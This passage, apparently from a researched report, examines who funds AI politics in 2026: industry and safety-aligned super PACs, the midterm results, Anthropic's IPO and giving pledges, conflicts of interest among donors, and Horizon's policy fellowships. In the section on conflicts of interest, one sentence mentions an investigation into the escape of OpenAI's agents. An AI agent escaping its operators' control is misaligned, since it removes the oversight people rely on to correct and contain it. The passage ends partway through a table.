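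This freedom may not last, even on the generous assumption that the institute can still draw on all of the $372.7 million that left its books in 2022. The $17.4 million it spent in 2024 was just under 5% of that sum, a rate that many endowments can sustain indefinitely. The $46.2 million it spent in 2025 was 12%, and at that pace the money would run out in about eight years unless investments replaced it.

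## Industry and billionaire money for pro-innovation groups, compared

The Future of Life Institute told Buterin that it had turned to politics partly to counter the AI companies' lobbying money. The companies, their executives and their investors spend heavily on American politics, mainly on elections and lobbyists. Safety-aligned donors have mainly paid for research and staff, so which side spends more depends on which kinds of spending are counted.

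### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the best-funded election group on the industry's side, started with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook for AI that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). When it launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back.

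The group copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Citation Needed notes that the two share a strategist. Sledge describes the method as raising a very large fund, attacking candidates who want stricter rules and giving money to allies in both parties. The fund can have an effect before it buys any advertisements, because legislators may keep quiet to avoid becoming targets. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive Democrats in the House, said in July 2026 that many consultants were telling their clients to keep quiet about AI for this reason, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

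Four people had given almost all of the $75.5 million total by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million. Brockman gives in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms.

Leading the Future passes money to affiliated super PACs that buy the advertisements. Think Big works in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. Think Big had raised $25 million by mid-October, but Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that $24.5 million of this came from Leading the Future. Adding Think Big's receipts to Leading the Future's would therefore count that $24.5 million twice.

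In April the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That was almost twice what Leading the Future itself had declared in its filings. Some of the difference was probably money that donors had promised but not yet paid, and some may have gone to affiliates. At the end of 2025 Leading the Future held $39.3 million of the whole operation's $70 million in cash, according to NOTUS.

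Leading the Future did not receive all the money it was promised. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the group's part in a New York primary. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only named donor who usually supports Democrats, said in October that he would not give again. The group finished the elections with just over $20 million unspent.

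### Build American AI, Meta and Innovation Council Action

Build American AI is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, its only known donor. It argues for the kind of national framework that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz prefer. It can run advertisements that name a candidate and criticise their record on AI as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". NOTUS points out that the group then has to report only its yearly totals to the IRS, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much it spent on the midterms.

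Meta set up its own political committees to focus on the states, which have passed most of the country's AI laws. In March 2026, Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* put Meta's expected spending at roughly $65 million. Most of that was still idle in June. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker based on election filings and press reports, listed small committees for state races in Texas and Illinois and two dormant committees, one with $45 million for use nationwide and the other with about $20 million for California. Disclosure is simple because the money comes from one well-known company.

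Super PACs backed by Meta and by OpenAI's leaders argue that the safety-aligned groups are "doomers" who slow American progress and promote rules that would favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

Innovation Council Action announced a $100 million budget but is still not known to have spent anything on elections. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House, launched it to help candidates who support Trump's AI agenda. The White House had reportedly disliked Leading the Future's support for Democrats. Innovation Council Action also drew up a scorecard ranking members of Congress. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found deleted pages on the group's website that called worries about AI safety, energy use and job losses "hoaxes".

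In April an officer of the group closed a PAC that shared the group's website and had neither raised nor spent money. Later that year, though, the group sponsored an event with Breitbart News and registered a lobbyist.

Innovation Council's funders are unknown, so Popular Information's headline, which attributes the group's campaign to the "AI industry", goes further than the evidence. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found a Utah company filing that names three directors, two of whom are the president and the chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded. Craft replied that it is not a donor or involved, and that its employees may sit on non-profit boards in a personal capacity. The filing is evidence of a tie, since directors have legal control of an organisation, but it doesn't show that Sacks or his firm gave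 the group money.

### Think tanks and institutes

Funding for pro-innovation think tanks is much harder to estimate than funding for the super PACs. The Abundance Institute, the Utah group that published Weiss-Blatt's report on "technopanic", is a charity and does not have to name its donors publicly. It generally argues that governments should deal with harmful uses of AI through existing law rather than license the technology itself. Its chief executive, Christopher Koopman, used to run the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, which began in 2017 with help from a $25 million gift by the Charles Koch Foundation to the university's business school.

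Koch has funded libertarian research for decades. His network also supports the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, whose scholars popularised "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show they will cause serious harm. Koch held these views long before the debate over chatbots, and he is not an AI investor in the way that Andreessen is. His support for these groups is therefore more like Moskovitz's philanthropy than a company's lobbying.

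Technology companies support other groups directly. Chamber of Progress, a centre-left trade association, has listed Amazon, Apple and Google among its corporate partners. Google publishes the names of many policy groups it supports, but not how much it gives each one. If a foundation's tax return lists a grant as general support, the money could pay for work on AI, housing or school choice.

Nobody seems to publish a tally of gifts to pro-innovation groups like the one the AI safety community keeps of its own grants. The sums could still be large. Without a tally, defenders of Coefficient Giving have to guess at them, while its critics can quote its grants to the dollar.

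### What each side raised and spent

For the election groups, filings and the groups' own statements allow a rough comparison up to the end of the midterms:

| Group | Raised or promised | Spent on the midterms | Largest known donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | $140 million | at least $54 million | Andreessen, $25 million; Horowitz, $25 million; the Brockmans, $25 million |
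| Build American AI | not public | not public | Leading the Future |
| Meta's committees | $65 million | little by June | Meta |
| Innovation Council Action | $100 million | nothing on record | none named |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | at least $80 million | $63 million | Anthropic, $20 million early in 2026 and $20 million later; Dario Amodei, $1 million |

Public First Action probably raised more than the table shows. When it announced at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, according to a person who spoke to Axios. Anthropic's gifts had reached $40 million by September, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, but it seems to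 combine the June total with gifts up to September. Unless the June total already included the second gift as a pledge, the group had raised at least $100 million by September, and Anthropic's share was two-fifths or less.

Anthropic had ruled out election work, so most of the money for the advertisements still came from unnamed donors. By the end of September, Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm, had raised $20.7 million, and Transformer's tracker shows that $15.4 million of it came directly from Public First Action. Citation Needed lists the same PAC as raising only $2.9 million but spending $16 million, so its fundraising figure evidently leaves out most transfers within the network.

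The spending figures come from NDTV Profit, and the $63 million is Public First's own number. The two networks' figures total $117 million, but Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted only $79 million in spending by AI super PACs on races for Congress. The $38 million difference may have gone to state races, staff and advertisements that don't legally count as campaigning. Leading the Future, for instance, spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. Public First's figure is harder to check than Leading the Future's, so Public First's apparent lead of $9 million is uncertain.

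### What the midterm spending achieved

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded the morning after the vote that the industry's PACs had failed and the safety PACs had "won big". His verdict is worth checking against other accounts because Transformer, which published it, depends on Coefficient Giving. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* for TIME, also found that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn money into victories.

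Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but Leading the Future often chose people who were going to win anyway. In the Texas primaries, American Mission spent $747,550 on one Republican and $511,025 on another, and both won more than half the vote, enough to avoid a run-off. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* cites these as races that were never close. Public First entered some harder races, such as Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina, which she won narrowly after the group spent more than $1.6 million.

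The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which makes developers of the most advanced models publish their safety protocols and report safety breaches. In the June primary, Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million, almost a quarter of its midterm budget, supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The attack on Bores mobilised safety donors and cost Leading the Future Brockman's second $25 million.

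After that, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a November race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". About half of the $4.8 million came through Building the Future, a new super PAC. According to Transformer's tracker, its filings up to the end of September showed no income and therefore no donors.

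Leading the Future entered the competitive Senate race in South Carolina and, according to NDTV Profit, also backed Cindy Hyde-Smith, the Republican senator for Mississippi, whose race was still too close to call two days after the vote. Hashim's description of South Carolina as the only competitive race it entered therefore isn't quite right. One or two Senate races are too few to measure the money's effect.

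The national swing to the Democrats is also enough to explain most of the results. They won in Kansas and Texas as well as South Carolina, and in the closest contests most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes another in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. AI mattered to many voters but decided the vote of very few. The two polls are compatible because the first asked people to name one issue and the second let them pick several.

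Donors also can't count on the support of the candidates they help elect. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future helped in Florida, came out for state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center predicted in September that the spending would "absolutely" pay off in the new Congress. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members will now fear voters more than the industry's money.

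Leading the Future has an easier task than Public First because it can succeed by stopping or weakening a bill, whereas Public First needs the House, the Senate and the president to agree on one. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election, so a few dozen senators who are grateful to the group or nervous about it might be enough to block one. The election results would not show whether the money has bought this kind of influence.

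### Who is outspent

The safety network probably spent slightly more than the industry network on midterm campaigning. In Bores's race, it spent nearly twice as much. People who say the industry's super PACs badly outspent safety advocates are therefore wrong about 2026, though they had good reason to expect that outcome.

The comparison is very different if promised money is counted. Leading the Future, Meta and Innovation Council Action together announced or set aside about $305 million, roughly three times what Public First is likely to have raised. But less than a fifth of that $305 million is known to have been spent on campaigning. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found a similar gap on both sides in July, when the two main networks had spent at least $44 million on congressional candidates out of the more than $200 million they said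 they had raised.

The industry's total also grows if donations are counted by donor instead of by group. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts Andreessen and Horowitz's political giving at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million. More than half of that went to causes other than Leading the Future, mostly Republican ones, so it is hard to count all of it as AI money. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, over three times as much as the two AI networks combined. He owns an AI company but also signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so he doesn't clearly belong to either side.

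Campaigners against corporate money in politics disagree about the total too. Tech Oversight Project's *Election 2026* (2026) counted more than $237 million raised by 17 committees by mid-June. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counted $60 million from large technology and AI corporations, including $50.1 million for Leading the Future. The $50.1 million equals the combined gifts from Andreessen, Horowitz and Perplexity's affiliate, so Public Citizen apparently counts the two investors' gifts as their firm's and excludes the Brockmans'.

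The safety side looks far richer when grants are included. Its funders gave about half a billion dollars in 2025, several times what either network spent on the midterms, but at most $300 million of those grants was for policy. Critics who count laboratory research as political influence should also count AI companies' own research, which costs many billions of dollars a year and would make philanthropy a small part of the total.

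The companies' advantage is clearest in lobbying. Five large technology firms spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, an average of almost $14 million each. A charity that uses the tax code's fixed limit may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying. Matching the five firms would therefore take 69 of the largest safety charities lobbying at that limit, and far fewer exist. The firms' total includes lobbying on taxes, competition law and other subjects besides AI, but it excludes state lobbying and trade association dues.

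The $69 million in company lobbying falls within the range for Coefficient Giving's policy grants in 2025, $40 million to $190 million, so it is less clear that lobbying dwarfs grants to think tanks, as defenders of the safety-aligned donors sometimes suggest. But a company's lobbyist can ask for a change to a particular clause in the week that a committee votes on it, whereas a grant may pay for three years of research that a senator's staff never read.

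### Money that crosses the line

All these comparisons put Anthropic on the safety side, although it is one of the largest AI companies and has a commercial interest in the rules. Counting its $40 million as industry money would change the two main networks' fundraising totals from about $140 million for industry and $100 million for safety to about $180 million and $60 million. That would be the right way to measure how much AI companies and their leaders spend on politics, but not how much money supports light regulation, because Public First spends its money arguing for the opposite.

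Some people who work at AI companies also give to the opposing side. Public First's super PAC received $250,000 from Kate Woolverton, who works at Google DeepMind, according to Transformer's tracker, and Jobs and Democracy PAC received $50,000 from Todor Markov of Meta's superintelligence lab. These were personal gifts, and Meta was funding its own committees. OpenAI is also divided. Its president helped fund Leading the Future, but employees talked him out of giving more.

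Some think tanks have received support from both AI safety and libertarian donors. The Foundation for American Innovation took money from the Koch network in its earlier years, when it was called the Lincoln Network, and Tallinn's fund recommended $777,000 for it in 2025. It could appear on lists of both safety-funded and libertarian-funded groups, and a reader couldn't learn its position on a particular AI bill from either list.

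Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a campaigner for less money in politics, told The New Republic that he would prefer neither network to exist, but that while the Supreme Court allows such spending, he would rather some of it supported regulation. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that the flood of money into both camps had polarised the field. As a result, she said, officials now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

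## Funders' shares in AI companies

Two of the largest safety-aligned donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, bought shares in Anthropic when it was new and little known. Critics suspect that they support regulation because it would make those shares more valuable. Some safety advocates worry instead that donors with money and friends at Anthropic will be lenient toward it.

### Who has owned what

Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, the year it opened. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. In 2023 Moskovitz promised in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that any returns "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He said he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to deal with the safety and security of powerful AI. He has since reportedly moved the shares into a non-profit vehicle. This makes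 the promise much harder to break, because a charity generally can't return its assets to a donor.

Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, invested far more, $500 million. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024 and used the money to repay customers, according to Fortune (2025). No safety group received the proceeds, so this investment is weak evidence of the interests of today's donors.

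Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI's non-profit a $30 million grant in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021. The grant gave Open Philanthropy a say in how OpenAI was run but no shares, so neither Moskovitz nor his foundation could profit from it when OpenAI grew. In 2016, OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Politico reported both payments but no evidence that one was made in return for the other.

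Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic are closer than Moskovitz's. He once shared a home with Dario Amodei, and in 2017 he married Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. He joined the company in early 2025. Its prospectus counts his options and stock units as part of Daniela's holding of about 241 million shares, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. At the IPO price of $83 a share, that holding is worth about $20 billion, before the cost of exercising the options. Karnofsky still appears on lists of Coefficient Giving's directors. If those lists are current, an Anthropic employee with a very large family stake in the company helps oversee the main funder of groups that study it.

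A director may also have influence over a company without owning a stake in it. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was one of four members of Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company.

### The pledges of 2026

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public described its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity. The filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable, as Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, pointed out. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The pledge's value depends almost entirely on the share price:

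| Date in 2026 | Founders' combined holdings | 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| January, from an estimate of their net worth | $26 billion | $21 billion |
| 26 October, latest private price | $99 billion | $79 billion |
| 18 November, offer price of $83 | $140 billion | $112 billion |
| 19 November, opening price of $111.50 | $188 billion | $150 billion |

The January row uses a Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion per founder, which Fortune (2026) warned was already out of date. The November pledge of $112 billion comes from Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), and the opening price comes from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The pledge's paper value grew about sevenfold in ten months, although no founder had promised a larger share of their equity.

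If the founders keep their pledge, each would still have about $4 billion left at the offer price, so the pledge greatly reduces their financial interest in Anthropic without removing it. They would also keep control, because together they hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, however much of their other stock they give away. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes another special class of shares that gives employees votes on certain questions, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Dario Amodei can also vote 4.6 million shares that donor-advised funds already own.

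About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme that matches their pledges of stock, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company adds up to three times what an employee gives. Most of this money has not reached charities yet. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November.

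In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns. Anthropic promises not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. The promise still allows grants to think tanks, whose work often doesn't count as lobbying under US tax law.

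Coefficient Giving expects to advise some of these new donors. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger replied that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and said his organisation had less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He has a good case so far, since most of the money Coefficient Giving has directed came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, but "Anthropic Foundation" could become a more accurate description after 2027.

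### Would a licence make Anthropic richer?

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public end up serving the companies they regulate. In 2023 Deborah Raji told Politico that experts funded by Open Philanthropy might cause it by calling for AI licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with such a system, and that it would entrench those companies. Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would put "unique hurdles and costs" on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which would help start-ups that the rules did not cover.

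Raji and Levine were assuming different rules, and the difference matters. Suppose a licence costs each developer $100 million a year in testing, security and paperwork, a figure invented for illustration. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, so it would pay about 0.3% of its revenue, while a rival with revenue of $500 million would pay 20%.

A slow licensing office could cost Anthropic far more than the licence itself. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.96 billion. If a delay to a new model had prevented that rise, the company would have lost $5.4 billion in sales in one quarter.

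| Who needs a licence, and how long it takes | Anthropic | Small rival | Anthropic's shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers; quick approval | pays 0.3% of revenue | pays 20% of revenue and may give up | gain if customers of failed rivals bring in over $100 million in profit |
| Only the largest; quick approval | pays 0.3% of revenue | pays nothing | lose a little |
| Only the largest; three-month wait | could lose $5.4 billion in sales | gets three months to catch up | lose a lot |
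| All developers; three-month wait | could lose $5.4 billion in sales | pays 20% of revenue and waits too | probably lose, unless many rivals give up |

Shareholders clearly gain only if the rule covers small companies and works fast. Foreign developers outside the licensing system would make the result worse for Anthropic in every row. Raji's fear is therefore reasonable for a broad licence, but it does not apply well to many proposals from safety-aligned groups. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, for instance, both targeted developers of the largest or most advanced models. The Center for AI Safety's proposed limit on open-source models supports the critics better, because it was low enough to cover much smaller developers.

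The companies' own positions in 2023 don't match the theory very well either. Altman urged Congress to require licences, but Moskovitz had no shares in OpenAI from the grant. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The donor with shares in Anthropic was therefore funding experts who supported a rule that one of the company's founders had publicly rejected. Clark may have had tactical reasons, but critics who say the donors were serving Anthropic need to explain the disagreement.

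The theory is weaker still because Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, now Meta. The Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, proposed a limit that would have covered Meta's Llama 2. If Moskovitz still held Meta shares, he was paying for advocacy that could reduce their value.

Other rules would more clearly help Anthropic's shareholders. In explaining its gift to Public First Action, Anthropic says it supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and a crackdown on "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its model on a better model's answers. Both policies hold back foreign competitors and probably do Anthropic little harm. There may be excellent security reasons for them, but legislators should take Anthropic's financial interest into account when it recommends them.

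### Giving the profits away

Levine told Politico that it was "misguided" to think the funders or their grantees were after money. This is persuasive in Moskovitz's case. Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety work six years before Anthropic existed. His 2021 investment in Anthropic was at most $124 million, the size of the whole round, and less than 1% of the nearly $19 billion he was worth two years later. If the shares belong to a non-profit, he also can't spend the gains on himself.

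But a donor who gives away every dollar of profit may still want the profit to be large. At the offer price, a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares would reduce the value of the founders' pledges by about $11 billion. Someone who thinks charity can save a life from malaria for $5,000 might conclude that a rule that caused such a fall would lead to two million deaths. This calculation is far too simple, since malaria charities could not use that much money at that price, but it shows how a donor could oppose a good safety rule without any selfish motive. A promise to donate the proceeds does not remove this dependence on the share price.

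The Public Benefit Fund makes the dependence stronger. If Anthropic's value rose by 50% from the baseline and the board added the extra 2%, the fund's stake would grow from 5% to 7%, and its holding would more than double in value, from 5% to 10.5% of the company's original value. If the share price fell, the fund would lose value but its percentage stake would not change.

The OpenAI Foundation has a similar problem. It owns 26% of OpenAI, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, and most of its wealth is in that stake. It also legally controls the company, so delaying a dangerous product could reduce its own budget for grants. Donors with no history in AI safety are also looking to invest. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and a director of Anthropic, set up a donor-advised fund that expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering.

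TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for checking AI systems just when the checks mattered most. That would be true if a serious accident caused the fall, but if the cause was that customers found AI less useful than they had hoped, there might be less danger to check. An advantage of funding safety work through AI shares is that when the shares rise because AI is becoming more powerful, the money for safety rises with the risk.

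A safety group's findings could affect the value of its funders' shares in AI companies. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, helped investigate the escape of OpenAI's agents. If Anthropic had a similar accident after its employees had become major donors to Coefficient Giving, a damaging report from Redwood could lower the value of their shares and leave less money for Redwood's next grant. Redwood's researchers might publish it anyway, but outsiders would have less reason to trust a report that cleared the company.

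Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers individual employees' conflicts. Staff who investigate grants must list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might affect their judgement, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team can ask for an independent reviewer or take someone off a grant. Staff must disclose any gift worth over $50 that they can't politely refuse, and may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The policy discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

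These rules are sensible, but they work by passing a decision to a colleague who has no conflict of interest. If much of Coefficient Giving's budget came from Anthropic shares, every colleague would have the same conflict. Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares soon after the restrictions end and diversifying, or by promising grants several years ahead. Groups could also look for donors whose wealth has nothing to do with AI. The Future of Life Institute already relies on a cryptocurrency gift and refuses money from Anthropic.

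### The complaint that funders are too soft

Some of the people who fear AI most think ties to Anthropic have made funders timid. In the safety community's online discussions, they have accused Open Philanthropy of refusing to support anyone who tries to stop AI companies from building dangerous systems. They see personal ties, such as Karnofsky's marriage and the fact that he once lived with Dario Amodei, as a bigger conflict of interest than shares. They also say Open Philanthropy trusted the companies too much, and so steered the field towards testing models and asking companies for voluntary safety policies.

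One critic added that Open Philanthropy was fairly relaxed about attacks on OpenAI after relations with Altman broke down, but that grantees who told Anthropic to stop were taking a small risk. The same critic said that METR, Redwood's partner in the OpenAI investigation, had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest. METR's caution is better evidence than the critics' impressions, because it meant giving up money from a willing donor.

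Much of the rest is hearsay, some of it about why particular groups were turned down. Open Philanthropy might have refused them even if it had no ties to Anthropic. It may have thought that a campaign to halt AI would fail, or that inexperienced advocates would annoy legislators and make later work harder. Another contributor to the discussions suggested that its staff were less sure than their critics that advanced AI would be disastrous.

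Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and shares many of the critics' fears, shows why they do not want anyone to be gentle with Anthropic. In his reading, the company's filing plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly, and makes using AI to build better AI central to the business plan. He adds that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Someone who thinks that plan could end in catastrophe may believe that a funder hoping to advise Anthropic's employees on their giving would find it hard to object.

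Tallinn is the best counterexample. He invested in Anthropic and sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to ban superintelligence. A ban would probably lower Anthropic's share price more than any licence would. His investment evidently hasn't prevented the institute from calling for a ban, although he is only one of its five directors.

The critics on opposite sides could both be partly right. Ties to Anthropic might lead a funder to prefer rules the company can easily accept, such as safety tests and published plans, over either no rules or a halt. Much of what Coefficient Giving supports fits that description. But a funder that sincerely believed in moderate regulation would make similar choices, so Coefficient Giving's grants alone can't show which explanation is true.

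### The critics' own shares

In October 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. He argued for light rules on the grounds that China is the only other country able "to basically beat us in AI" (Fortune, 2025). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that effective altruists and the safety lobby had been allied with the left and were angry at losing influence. Neither argument depends on who owns shares in AI companies, but if Moskovitz's investments are relevant, Sacks's are too.

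Sacks's venture firm kept some of its AI holdings while he advised Trump, Hindustan Times reported. Whether those companies would gain from light rules depends on their size. If most are small, a licence required of all developers would hurt them, but one required only of the largest would give them an advantage. Sacks opposed strict rules more generally, so his financial interests are only a rough guide to his views, as are Moskovitz's. Sacks's position was more sensitive because he helped make government policy while his firm held the shares, whereas Moskovitz could only pay people to argue for a policy. Sacks's conflict became less serious, but did not disappear, when he left the adviser's job for the White House technology council.

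The financial interests of the main donors to Leading the Future match their policy views more clearly. The light national rules that Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman want would probably save money for the AI companies they invest in or run. The donors may also be right that such rules are best for the country. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic and have other AI businesses, so a full account of who stands to profit from AI policy would have to include them, although neither side calls them philanthropists.

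Others made the argument about capture two years before Sacks did, so it doesn't depend on his motives. They included Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that limits on who may do "risky" AI work would favour the leading companies. He and Raji both wanted government to act on the harm that AI systems were already doing, which would not have helped Sacks's investments.

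## Fellows, think tanks and newsrooms: what reporters found

Critics who think safety-aligned donors have captured AI policy need to show how the money reaches policymakers. In the most direct route reporters have found, the donors pay the salaries of people who work inside congressional offices, federal agencies and newsrooms, usually for about a year.

### How Horizon places a fellow

Open Philanthropy started what became the Horizon fellowship in 2022, with almost $3 million for the first class. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had recruited staff for CSET, ran the project and then turned it into a separate non-profit. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that think tanks thought it risky to hire technical experts without policy experience, so they hired policy people and taught them the basics of AI.

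Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's call for its 2027 class, which explains how fellows are selected, trained and placed. Applicants answer written questions, give references, sit interviews and do a short paid work test. From January to March, successful applicants train part-time and remotely, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and then meet in Washington for a weekend. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get more than one offer. The host then directs their work while Horizon pays them.

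A standard fellow has a base salary of $130,000, up from $105,000 in 2023, and stays for a year, with a possible second. Junior fellows have a base salary of $78,000, stay for six months and can work only at think tanks. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Those later careers are probably worth more to a donor than the work a fellow does in one year.

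The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico's October 2023 investigation. Outsiders who work full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days must follow the Senate's code of conduct. Horizon's own rule is to refuse money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. But a donor who believes that more AI experts in government will lead to better laws doesn't need to ask for a specific law.

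Zwetsloot said that Open Philanthropy was meant to be one funder among several. But in 2023, Good Ventures alone gave Horizon more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent non-profit.

### An old arrangement

Outside groups have paid for expert help in Congress for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) started its fellowship programme in 1973 with seven fellows on Capitol Hill and now places more than 250 a year across the federal government, according to *AAAS STPF*. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists many programmes, including ones run by a health foundation, a society for research on child development and a Sikh American group.

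TechCongress is the program most similar to Horizon. Travis Moore, a former House staffer, founded it because he had struggled to find experts when technology questions came up. It has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* reports that 30 of the first 123 became full-time congressional staff. TechCongress places people only in Congress, while Horizon also places them in agencies and think tanks, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum.

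TechCongress fellows also work on legislation. One fellow placed in the House Speaker's office, Victoria Houed, worked on a broadband bill and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. A Horizon fellow who drafted part of an AI bill would therefore be doing normal work for a fellow. Critics object to Horizon because its main funder has strong views on what AI law should say.

Congress could avoid the problem by hiring its own experts. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* that, as of October 2026, no member of the House appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI, although one Republican was recruiting one. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which cost $22 million a year when it closed in the 1990s. Replacing it would cost about $100 million a year, according to an estimate in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's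 AI knowledge gap*. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that he broadly welcomed privately funded fellows but wondered why Congress relied on them when it could "just hire" the expertise. Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

### What Politico found

Politico found Horizon fellows in the offices of the three senators who were leading on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. It also found them in two important committees, the office of a senator who wanted to license AI developers, and the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. It asked the congressional offices what their fellows did:

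| Office | Fellow's field | The office's answer |
|---|---|---|
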